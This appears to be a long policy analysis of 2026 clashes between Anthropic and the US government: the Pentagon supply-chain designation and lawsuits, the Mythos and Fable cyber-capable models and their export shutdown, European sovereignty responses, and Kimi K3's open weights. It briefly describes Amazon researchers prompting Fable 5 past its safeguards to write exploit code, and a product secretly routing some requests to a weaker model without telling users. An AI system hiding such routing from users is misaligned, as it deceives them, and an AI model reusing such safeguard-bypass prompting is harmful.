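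Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He called the two threats contradictory because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. The contradiction lies more in the measures themselves, since the government could hardly force Anthropic to supply Claude while forbidding the military to use it. A government can consistently depend on a supplier it distrusts.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

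That night OpenAI said it had agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified systems. Until shortly before, Anthropic had been the only frontier developer with models there. Amodei told his staff in a memo that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". After the memo leaked, Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, apologised for its tone and remarked that OpenAI itself had later called the announcement of its deal confusing.

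Negotiations continued after Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo set out the case for the designation, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What each power allows

| Measure | What the law allows | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changing suppliers | The Pentagon may choose whose models it buys | Not in dispute |
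| Defense Production Act | The President may make companies accept defence orders and fill them first | Threatened but not used |
| Section 3252, a military procurement law | The Pentagon may exclude a supplier from sensitive systems if an adversary might sabotage them | Designation struck down |
| Section 4713, a law for all federal purchasing | An agency may exclude a supplier if "any person" might manipulate its product | Designation upheld; rehearing requested |
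| Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic | Neither procurement law allows it | Struck down |

The government usually uses the Defense Production Act of 1950 to get priority on orders for something a company already makes. Hegseth wanted to use it to change the terms on which Anthropic supplied its product. Removing the two clauses from the contract would have been simple in principle. If the Pentagon also wanted a model without certain trained refusals, Anthropic's researchers would have had to train one, and it is unclear whether the Act could compel them to.

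Congress wrote section 3252 because it feared that foreign enemies would tamper with the electronics in American military systems. The law covers systems for intelligence, command and weapons. Before using it, the secretary must consult his officials, determine in writing that no milder measure would work, and inform Congress. It gives him no authority over other agencies or over a contractor's unrelated business. He could have used the statute to keep Claude out of a missile's control system, but the ban he announced would have stopped even a firm that cleaned barracks from paying for Claude to write its invoices.

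The letter Anthropic received on 4 March was much narrower than Hegseth's post. Amodei read it as barring customers from using Claude as a direct part of their Pentagon contracts but allowing every other use. More than a hundred worried business customers had already contacted Anthropic about the measures, and one partner moved a contract with the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. Anthropic estimated that the full ban would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

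### Two courts and two rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the laws send challenges to different courts. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the challenge to the section 3252 designation and the two social media orders went to Judge Lin in California, while the challenge to the section 4713 designation went directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

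Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond first. Her strongest evidence was Michael's four-page memo, the government's entire written rationale. In it, he wrote that Anthropic's risk level had risen partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

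The memo also claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. The government dropped this claim in court and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reasoning, which weighed a financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supplies during a war. The United States had gone to war with Iran days after the dispute became public. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

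Much of the difference comes from the statutes. Section 3252 requires an adversary, while section 4713 applies to anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to do certain tasks, whatever its motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" and did not dispute Lin's reading of section 3252.

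On that reading, almost any frontier developer could be a supply-chain risk, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether the ruling would also cover a logistics contractor that refuses to send employees into a war zone without protection. The reading also fits this dispute badly, because the two exclusions were in the contract and the Pentagon could test each new version of Claude before using it.

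The rulings conflict over free speech. Lin found that Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the measures. The D.C. Circuit found no causal connection and attributed the measures to the failed negotiations. The timing partly supports that view, because Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied it to the contract terms. But Amodei had been arguing his case in essays and interviews since January, and Michael complained at length about the publicity in his memo. Hegseth may have wanted to punish the refusal, the criticism or both. Neither explanation supports a real fear of sabotage, since the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for six months and was still trying to sign a contract.

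The section 4713 designation was still in force in November. The Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but other agencies could still buy it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because in three major cases since 2018 the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

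### Thompson's argument about power

In an essay written in the first days after the ban, Ben Thompson of Stratechery was less interested in who had the better legal case.

1. Rules matter only when somebody can enforce them. International law does not restrain the United States, because nobody can enforce it against the United States.
2. A few capabilities limit even what the strongest state can do. America can bomb Iran but cannot safely bomb North Korea, which has nuclear weapons.
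3. AI may become that powerful. Amodei himself compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.
4. A developer that insists on deciding how such a technology is used is building a power base that could rival the American military.
5. The United States will not tolerate an independent power base that seeks to escape its control.

Thompson concludes that Anthropic must accept a subordinate position and let Congress and the President decide how its models are used. Otherwise, he argues, the government will either destroy the company or remove Amodei. He says that current models are nowhere near this powerful and that he does not want Anthropic destroyed. He also thinks Hegseth's ban is extreme and probably goes beyond what the law allows.

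The first premise works less well inside a country than between countries, because American courts can enforce the law, whereas international law has no independent enforcer. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* reports that the administration let employees and contractors keep using Claude after Lin's March order. The government obeyed a judge even though it had far more force at its disposal than Anthropic did.

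Amodei's comparison is weak evidence for the third premise, since he was arguing about exports and said only that the sale was "a bit like" arming North Korea. Thompson is right, though, that a company can't tell Congress its product may outrank nuclear weapons and then expect the Pentagon to treat it as ordinary software. Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that in November a think tank close to Trump cited the company's own warnings about frontier models in support of the designation.

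The fourth premise conflates refusing a use with directing military force. The East India Company commanded an army and chose whom to fight. Anthropic declined to sell a service for two purposes, and Amodei wrote that military decisions belong to the Pentagon. The refusal did not deprive the Pentagon of any soldiers, aircraft or weapons it already had.

A developer's refusal can still amount to control if the buyer has no other supplier. Anthropic had been the only developer on the classified networks, but for less than two years and largely because its models were approved first. The Pentagon replaced it within hours of the ban, at least on paper. If one developer were for a long time the only supplier of something the military needed, its terms of service would in effect become military policy, and Thompson's fourth premise would be close to true.

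The best evidence for Thompson's view comes from Michael. He said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either exclusion. Michael was defending a claim in his own memo, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any further role in operations. But if he described the offer correctly, Anthropic would have had a veto in those two areas, and an officer facing an attack might have had to telephone the company for permission to use an autonomous weapon.

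The fifth premise has a mixed record as a prediction. Britain tolerated the East India Company's army for about a century because the Company brought in money. The American government softened towards Anthropic in a few weeks. In April the company announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. White House officials were soon discussing it with Amodei, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using it. In both cases the state showed some tolerance because the holder of power was useful to it, whereas Thompson would expect the state to respond more harshly to greater power.

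His choice between submission and destruction also leaves out several other options. After 1946 the US government owned the country's fissile material, but companies still ran the plants. Some people now propose nationalising frontier AI, and a state can also license developers, regulate them or buy from several at once.

### Luckey's argument about elections

Thompson also quotes Palmer Luckey, founder of the arms company Anduril, who asks whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. Luckey adds that the terms in dispute have no fixed meaning. Somebody has to decide what counts as autonomous or defensive, and whether a defensive weapon may protect an asset during an attack. If the supplier's contract sets the limit, the supplier gets a say in each of these decisions.

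Luckey's argument would apply just as well to a supplier of cameras or lorries, because it doesn't depend on how powerful AI becomes. It does depend on democracy, so it gives a dictatorship no right to crush an independent developer, even though Thompson's argument implies that a dictatorship would do so too.

Luckey is right that voters can remove a president but can't remove Amodei. Still, the right to decide what the military does doesn't include the right to make every company help. The Pentagon could reject Anthropic's terms and buy from another company, as it did, so elected officials kept the decision. Luckey's argument would be stronger if every capable developer imposed the same two limits, because together they would then have overruled the government.

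His point about definitions is harder to answer. Anthropic says its exclusions cover broad areas of use and do not involve it in operations, but an officer would still have to decide during an operation whether a task was excluded. Any limit has this problem, including one written by Congress. But a court or a congressional committee can say what a statute means, while a company interpreting its own contract answers mainly to its owners.

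Luckey's principle also counts against how the government acted. Congress is elected too, and it limited section 3252 to threats from adversaries. When Hegseth announced a boycott that no statute allowed, he set aside a decision by elected officials.

### Coercion, and limits set by law

Several of the government's critics saw that boycott as the real danger. Lin wrote that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". National Review, a conservative magazine, called the designation "plain old bullying" in April. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues more broadly that the D.C. Circuit's ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense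 Supply Risk Ban*).

This objection holds even if Anthropic's exclusions were wrong. A government that can ruin a supplier over a contract dispute can use the same threat to get what Congress would refuse it, including surveillance of its own citizens. Thompson would reply that a state facing a real rival will not wait for Congress to pass a law. That may be true, but in February 2026 the Pentagon was dealing with a supplier that had offered to help it move to a competitor.

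Thompson and Amodei are both uneasy about AI surveillance. Amodei says the law has not caught up with what AI makes possible, and Thompson wants new laws and stronger oversight. They disagree about what a developer may do until Congress acts. Amodei would write the limit into his contracts, but Thompson thinks an unelected executive should not do so.

A statute would protect people better than a contract. It would apply to every supplier, so the Pentagon could not avoid it by switching from Anthropic to OpenAI, and it would still apply if Anthropic changed its position or replaced its chief executive. But Congress has known for years that agencies buy personal data without warrants, and members of both parties have objected without ending the practice. Thompson himself notes that the National Security Agency has interpreted the law creatively. As long as the agency that wants to use the data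 also interprets the law in secret, "any lawful use" is a weaker limit than it sounds, and a supplier's refusal is one of the few outside checks.

### Whether a developer could defy its state

Anthropic refused to sign a contract and then went to court. It did not break a law or ignore an order. The American constitution, which only American courts can enforce, protected it. A developer that tried to defy the state would need some other protection.

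Losing access to computing power would be Anthropic's first problem. Thompson points out that Anthropic relies on Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all have Pentagon contracts, and he assumes that the same is true of NVIDIA. Taken literally, Hegseth's ban would have made these companies choose between the military and Anthropic. If they had chosen the military, Anthropic could not have served its customers or trained its next model, even though the government had not used physical force.

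The suppliers also have something to lose. *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) reported that Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and was relying on it as the main customer for Amazon's AI chips. Amazon therefore has a strong reason to lobby for Anthropic, but little reason to break the law for it.

Electricity and staff are no easier to protect, since the government can reach both. Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out. The staff do have some leverage, because the government could not train the next Claude without people who know how. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so the Pentagon could not count on easily hiring replacements from those companies.

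To defy Washington for long, a developer would need its own chips and power plants, enough customers outside the United States to pay for them, and researchers willing to leave or models able to do their work. It would also need a country to move to, but any other country would have the same powers over data centres on its territory and might use them with fewer legal restraints. The developer could also lose its supply of new chips by moving, since the November 2026 rule favours buyers with headquarters in the United States.

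A developer is more likely to gain power over its government by becoming hard to replace. Mythos made Anthropic somewhat harder to replace, and officials who had called the company a security risk in March wanted its help in April. Their interest gave Anthropic some bargaining power, but when the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off foreign users in June, it protested and then obeyed.

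## Claude Mythos and Fable, from chosen users to a government shutdown

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and let only about fifty organisations use it. Nine weeks later, the Commerce Department took over deciding who could use Anthropic's strongest models.

### Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model whose programming skill makes it very good at finding flaws in other people's software, including some that let an attacker crash a machine or take control of it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives three examples. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. In Linux, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's account into control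 of the whole machine. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic feared such a model would make large AI-driven attacks more likely that year.

Anthropic let defenders use the model first, through a scheme called Project Glasswing. Its named partners were Amazon's cloud division, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic chose them all, although it was discussing the model with American officials. It offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

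The partners gained time to search their own products before attackers had a comparable tool. By early June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Everyone who uses a partner's software benefits once the partner repairs it. But some partners, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and competitors outside the scheme did not have the model. Repairs also lagged well behind discoveries, and Anthropic called checking, reporting and patching the new bottleneck. Until a flaw is patched, someone using another strong model could find it too.

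On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations would eventually need tools this powerful, so for the time being Anthropic was deciding which of them would be protected first.

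The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos but opposes making such restrictions routine, because less scrupulous companies could use them to control what people may ask and what answers they get. Anthropic itself gave an example in June, when it released a public version of the model that passed requests resembling distillation to a weaker model without telling the user. AI researchers protested, and two days after the release the company apologised and made the switch visible.

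### How long Anthropic led

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models on a simulated company network where an attacker must complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert about twenty hours. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete them all. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also done so by May, so Anthropic's exclusive lead on this measure lasted about a month.

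The real figure is less certain because Anthropic and some of its partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, and OpenAI presumably had GPT-5.5 for some time before anyone outside tested it. The simulated network is also weakly defended, so finishing the test does not mean that a model could break into a well-run bank.

Anthropic gave a much longer estimate on 2 June, saying it expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months. That estimate was for when the capability would be common, not for when the first competitor would have it. At the end of June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) still ranked its newest version, Mythos 5, above every other model at finding and exploiting flaws. That may have been true, but Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so. A customer whom Anthropic refused in May could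 already look for a substitute at OpenAI.

Competitors had responded by building their own models, then restricting them in much the same way. In September OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The version on general release refuses advanced cyber requests. In April Anthropic had withheld a whole model, including its ability to write ordinary software or summarise documents. OpenAI's narrower restriction leaves the public with more of the model's uses, but it works only if users can't get around the filters.

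Anthropic later moved from invitations towards applications. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies. The Glasswing members have moved to one of these levels.

### A voluntary review and a compulsory licence

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that would give the government a part in these choices. The order, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told several agencies to design a voluntary system within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of cyber ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before letting other trusted partners, chosen jointly by the developer and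 the government, use it. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14.

The order also specified that its review provisions did not authorise compulsory licences. This limit did not apply when the Commerce Department acted under export law, because the order did not change the agencies' existing powers.

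On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

The letter that shut down Mythos and Fable came from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Its licence requirement depended on citizenship, so its terms allowed an American in Paris to use Fable 5 without a licence, but not a Frenchman in Texas. Anthropic had to shut out Americans too, because an internet connection shows roughly where users are but not their citizenship. Anthropic's older models kept running, so customers could go back to the previous version of Claude.

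Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the letter proves the voluntary approach had failed within ten days. This judgment is a little harsh on the June order, because the agencies still had until August to set up the review. Anthropic had also let the American and British governments test Fable's safeguards before release. The larger problem was that neither government nor company had agreed in advance what to do if somebody found a weakness after release.

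### How the letter worked, and whether it was lawful

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, the kind of private notice that the Commerce Department has long sent to chip exporters. Such a letter imposes a licence requirement at once, without the notice and public comment that come with an ordinary rule. These letters usually concern particular customers and often come before a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but Lutnick's covered every foreigner in the world.

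The law firm Mayer Brown found two legal grounds in it. The first is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is a power to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the firm considers that risk real, given what the models could reportedly do, but knows of no precedent for using the second power to restrict people in every country.

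The department had also never treated a running model as something a company could export. The abandoned Diffusion Framework of 2025 covered only weights. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that a foreigner who uses software on a remote American server does not receive an export, as long as nobody sends him the software. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests its members thought the law did not yet cover it.

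Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separates three things the government might have been controlling.

- Weights are the easiest to fit into the law, but they never leave Anthropic's servers. A control on them would affect only the company's foreign staff, possibly including the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.
- Dangerous answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build or use a cyberweapon.
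- All foreign use of the model is the hardest to justify. Most people ask for nothing dangerous, so the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous requests from the rest.

His view that the authority was plausible therefore fits a narrower order better than the one Anthropic described. He wants Congress to decide whether frontier models should need licences and, if so, to set clear standards.

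An American customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute allowed the directive. The company, which had employees in Canada, told the court that losing Fable 5 was making it less viable. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls a week later. As in Bernstein's encryption case, the government changed its policy before it had to defend the old one through to a final ruling.

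### Four explanations for the order

Amazon raised the alarm after its researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reported this to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the technique made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

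Anthropic said on the day of the order that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. It later ran the exploit task on eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had a stake in the result, but its account has some outside support. Tech Policy Press reported that a security researcher who saw the work called it defensive research and rejected the word "jailbreak" (a way round a model's safeguards). The New York Times reported that some of the officials involved later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading.

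A second explanation, reported by Semafor, is that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The Executive Brief repeated the claim in *White House export curbs on Anthropic’s Mythos followed China-access fears, Semafor reports*. The group might have distilled the model or tried to work out how Anthropic had built it. But the report rests on a single source.

Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions two more explanations for the order. Some people claimed that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. Others saw the order as a continuation of the quarrel with the Pentagon. Hegseth publicly welcomed the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

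Concern about the safeguards is the most likely main reason, because officials first asked for the model to be fixed or withdrawn and lifted the controls once Anthropic had blocked the technique. But if GPT-5.5 could do the same, that doesn't explain why they acted only against Anthropic. Fear of China would fit the letter's reference to military intelligence and the slower return of Mythos 5 to foreign users. Ill will may have made officials more willing to believe the worst about Anthropic, though nobody has shown that it was the deciding factor.

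Amazon's role is awkward whichever explanation is right, because it is Anthropic's investor, supplier and competitor. Rasser objects that the government shut down two products because of a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary, with no independent check. Amazon may well have acted in good faith, but a developer could use such a report to ruin a competitor's launch. The government had no procedure for telling an honest warning from a self-serving one.

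### The terms of return

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The partners were American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not lift the controls on Fable 5.

The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* gives the same date. Anthropic says it restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, which means the models were off for nearly 19 days. Rasser dates the return to 30 June and counts 18 days of shutdown, probably because the count stops at the end of the controls rather than the first day customers could log in.

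Anthropic had to change the product, and trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stops more harmless programming requests. It promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to supply staff and compute for government testing. According to Anthropic, Commerce Department researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, and if so, any weakness in the old ones hardly justified a worldwide shutdown.

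Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement a fragile truce. The settlement left the state with much more influence over access than it had in April. Anthropic had picked the first Glasswing partners alone, but by late June it needed the government's approval to restore their access to Mythos 5. At the end of the month, it was still working with officials on access for the rest, at home and abroad.

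Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another company showed its next models to the government and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group whose names it had shared with officials. The company called this a short-term step. The executive order had described almost exactly this procedure as voluntary, and legally it probably was, but any developer considering refusal had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Tech Policy Press describes the result as a de facto licensing regime, in which officials decide which models go to the public and which go only to approved users.

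### Chokepoints

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman developed a theory that fits the position of countries outside the United States. Global networks have hubs, such as the system banks use to send each other payment messages. A state with authority over a hub can cut an opponent off, which they call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. Woodward and Rogoyski apply this theory to frontier AI, where the hubs are a handful of models and the cloud services that run them.

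The shutdown was an example of the first effect, whatever Washington intended. AI services also make the second possible. Anthropic kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attacks on its safeguards, and on 30 June it promised to tell the government about significant patterns of misuse. Both are reasonable security measures, but they also mean that a foreign company's use of Fable leaves a record with an American firm that has agreed to report such patterns to the American government.

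Frontier AI is a weaker chokepoint than bank messaging in one respect, because users can switch independently. A bank needs the network that other banks use, whereas a hospital that uses AI to summarise contracts can change models without anyone else changing. In June, foreign users still had GPT-5.5, older versions of Claude, and Chinese models that anyone could download. To cut them off from frontier AI altogether, Washington would have had to act against several American companies at once, and China would have had to cut them off too.

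Farrell and Newman's theory also implies that coercion gives people a reason to leave the network, especially when it is repeated. Within hours, European politicians began talking about leaving. Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Jordan Bardella, on the nationalist right, used the shutdown to urge support for Mistral, a French developer, while Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, spoke of a digital colony of the United States. A European Commission spokesman said the shutdown showed the need for technological sovereignty.

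### A security measure or a weapon

In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis, a professor of law at Grenoble, thinks this reaction misread the order. He had criticised the order himself for sorting people by nationality rather than by the danger they posed, because a criminal with an American passport could have kept his access while a French engineer defending a hospital would have lost hers. But he argues that the nationality rule came from the legal tool used, not from a wish to hurt Europe.

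The administration reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone, including Americans. When the company refused, officials turned to export law because they could use it that day. None of the alternatives would have worked as quickly. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes substantially from abroad. The Defense Production Act is meant for getting things made and is poorly suited to taking them off the market. No agency can recall an AI model the way the Food and Drug Administration can recall a drug. Export law regulates what foreigners receive, so the order had to restrict foreigners' access. Americans then lost the models as well, and officials seemed content with that.

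This is persuasive about the letter of 12 June, but less so about the letter of 26 June, which restored American organisations' access to Mythos 5 while defenders abroad kept waiting. That may have been ordinary caution, since officials know more about companies at home, but for an electricity company in Spain it had the same effect as a policy of putting Americans first.

Dependence is no safer if the motive is innocent, as Christakis says. A single government withdrew a product from the whole world after a reported ninety-minute ultimatum, without publishing its evidence or consulting its allies. A state planning its hospitals or cyber defence has to consider what Washington can do and who might be in office the next time it acts.

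### From GPS to Galileo

Europe built its own navigation satellites, Galileo, merely because the United States could deny it GPS in a crisis. Galileo and the Russian and Chinese alternatives to GPS together cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a promise of access is never fully credible while the other side can cut it off. They think the problem is worse with AI, because a private company stands between the two governments and owes its first duties to shareholders, creditors and its home state.

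William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, gives other examples in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. Strict American rules on night-vision equipment, communications satellites and fast computers also encouraged buyers to go elsewhere and other countries to develop alternatives. But he says loose controls let the goods reach China and Russia. He thinks neither policy works well and the United States can only try to stay ahead.

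Galileo is an encouraging example for European governments, but it would be hard to repeat with frontier AI. Navigation satellites do roughly the same job from one decade to the next, so Europe became independent once it had paid for a good system. A frontier model falls behind within months, so Europe would have to pay for the equivalent of a new Galileo again and again, at a higher price each time.

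Customers who only want to avoid being cut off can choose a weaker model from someone else. CEPA, an American think tank, says European and Asian customers are already looking for less erratic suppliers. It is hard to tell how many left because of the shutdown, since Chinese models were attracting customers with lower prices anyway.

### What a middle power can build

Governments answered the shutdown mostly with money and plans they had already announced. The European Union's InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion and to support four or five data centres of about 100,000 chips each. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 alone has some 550,000 chips. Britain launched a £500 million fund for domestic AI companies in April, and in June it published a £1.1 billion hardware plan, which includes a national supercomputer for 2030. Britain's current flagship supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, draws about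 5 megawatts, while a cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much.

Countries that buy data centres also remain dependent on the United States. A study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that about 70 per cent of national AI projects had a foreign partner, usually an American one. The United Arab Emirates has put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, but it still relies on American chips and had to accept limits on its cooperation with China to get them.

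Woodward and Rogoyski think almost no state, including Britain, can afford to train frontier models. They estimate that one such model in late 2027 will cost between one and three billion dollars, and a state that paid for one would have to pay more for the next. They list four things that a state without a frontier developer can afford, with rough costs.

| What the state builds | Rough cost | What it protects against |
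|---|---|---|
| Its own data centres, running open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Another state withdrawing a model |
| Legal control over its data, and the right to audit AI systems in use | Modest, mainly for lawyers and institutions | Foreigners seeing sensitive information |
| Open-weight models adapted to national languages and needs | Under ten million dollars per model | Developers ignoring small markets |
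| Staff who can test and run models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Having to trust a developer's own claims |

The data centres would have helped most in June, but only if the government had already stored a model's weights and practised switching to it. A licensed model is a less reliable backup than an open-weight one because the company that licenses it may receive a letter too. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that important organisations use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and keep an open-weight model in reserve.

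Such a reserve would be enough for most office work and much cyber defence, such as sorting security logs and deciding which repairs are urgent. It would not match the best models at finding unknown flaws, the task Glasswing's partners were using Mythos for. A state with only the reserve might face attackers who had a newer model than its own.

Testing is Britain's strongest point, but testing alone gives it little control over access to a model. The AI Security Institute had spent part of the spring trying to break Fable's safeguards, so British officials probably knew the model better than any other foreign government did, yet in June they lost access at the same time as everyone else.

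Woodward and Rogoyski therefore call Britain's remaining exposure diplomatic rather than technical. They want dependent states to negotiate for published criteria, advance warning and exemptions for allied defenders, as countries do for energy supplies. Washington would have some reason to agree, because American developers earn a growing share of their income abroad and need machines from the Netherlands and chips from Taiwan. A written promise would be worth having, but only as a supplement, because the United States could break it in an emergency, when an ally would most need the model.

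## Kimi K3 and the release of open weights

Within weeks of the Fable shutdown, governments that wanted a model Washington could not switch off had a strong candidate in Kimi K3. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company founded in 2023, announced the model on 16 July 2026 and was its only supplier until it published the weights on 27 July. Since then, anyone with enough chips has been able to run K3, and neither Moonshot nor any government can recall the copies.

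### The release and its licence

Moonshot AI, in *Kimi K3* (2026), admitted that the model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but claimed that it consistently beat the other models in its tests. The company had practical reasons to publish the model's weights. According to Interconnected's analysis *Kimi's Tightrope*, the first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that Moonshot decided to publish the weights of later ones. Moonshot was also short of chips. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the company stopped taking new subscribers three days after the launch because demand had overwhelmed its machines. Once the weights were public, other companies could serve K3 on their own machines.

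The licence lets anyone use K3 for free inside an organisation or build it into a product, though the largest commercial users must display K3's name. A company that sells access to the model itself must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million in any twelve months, according to the clause quoted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026). Almost every cloud company exceeds that limit. On the day of the release, seven hosts offered K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and most charged the same price as Moonshot.

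Moonshot gave up technical control over the file but kept some legal control over the hosts through the clause, which also gives the US government a way to intervene. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who doubts that courts would let the government forbid a plain download, because the law may exempt transfers of information. A contract with a Chinese company is easier to forbid. The Commerce Department can block some transactions with foreign adversaries, and sanctions could make the agreement illegal for American hosts. Neither measure would remove copies that have already been downloaded, such as one on a hospital's server in Lyon.

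### What it takes to run a copy

Moonshot released K3's 2.8 trillion weights at about four bits, or half a byte, per weight. The file is 1.56 terabytes rather than 1.4, partly because the format also stores scaling factors for groups of weights. Twelve of NVIDIA's H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each, can hold it. At one byte per weight, the weights would fill 2.8 terabytes and take up about 20 H200s, with almost no room for the text the model is working on.

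K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights to produce each token, or word fragment. This saves computation but little memory, because the next token may need different weights, so all of them have to stay loaded.

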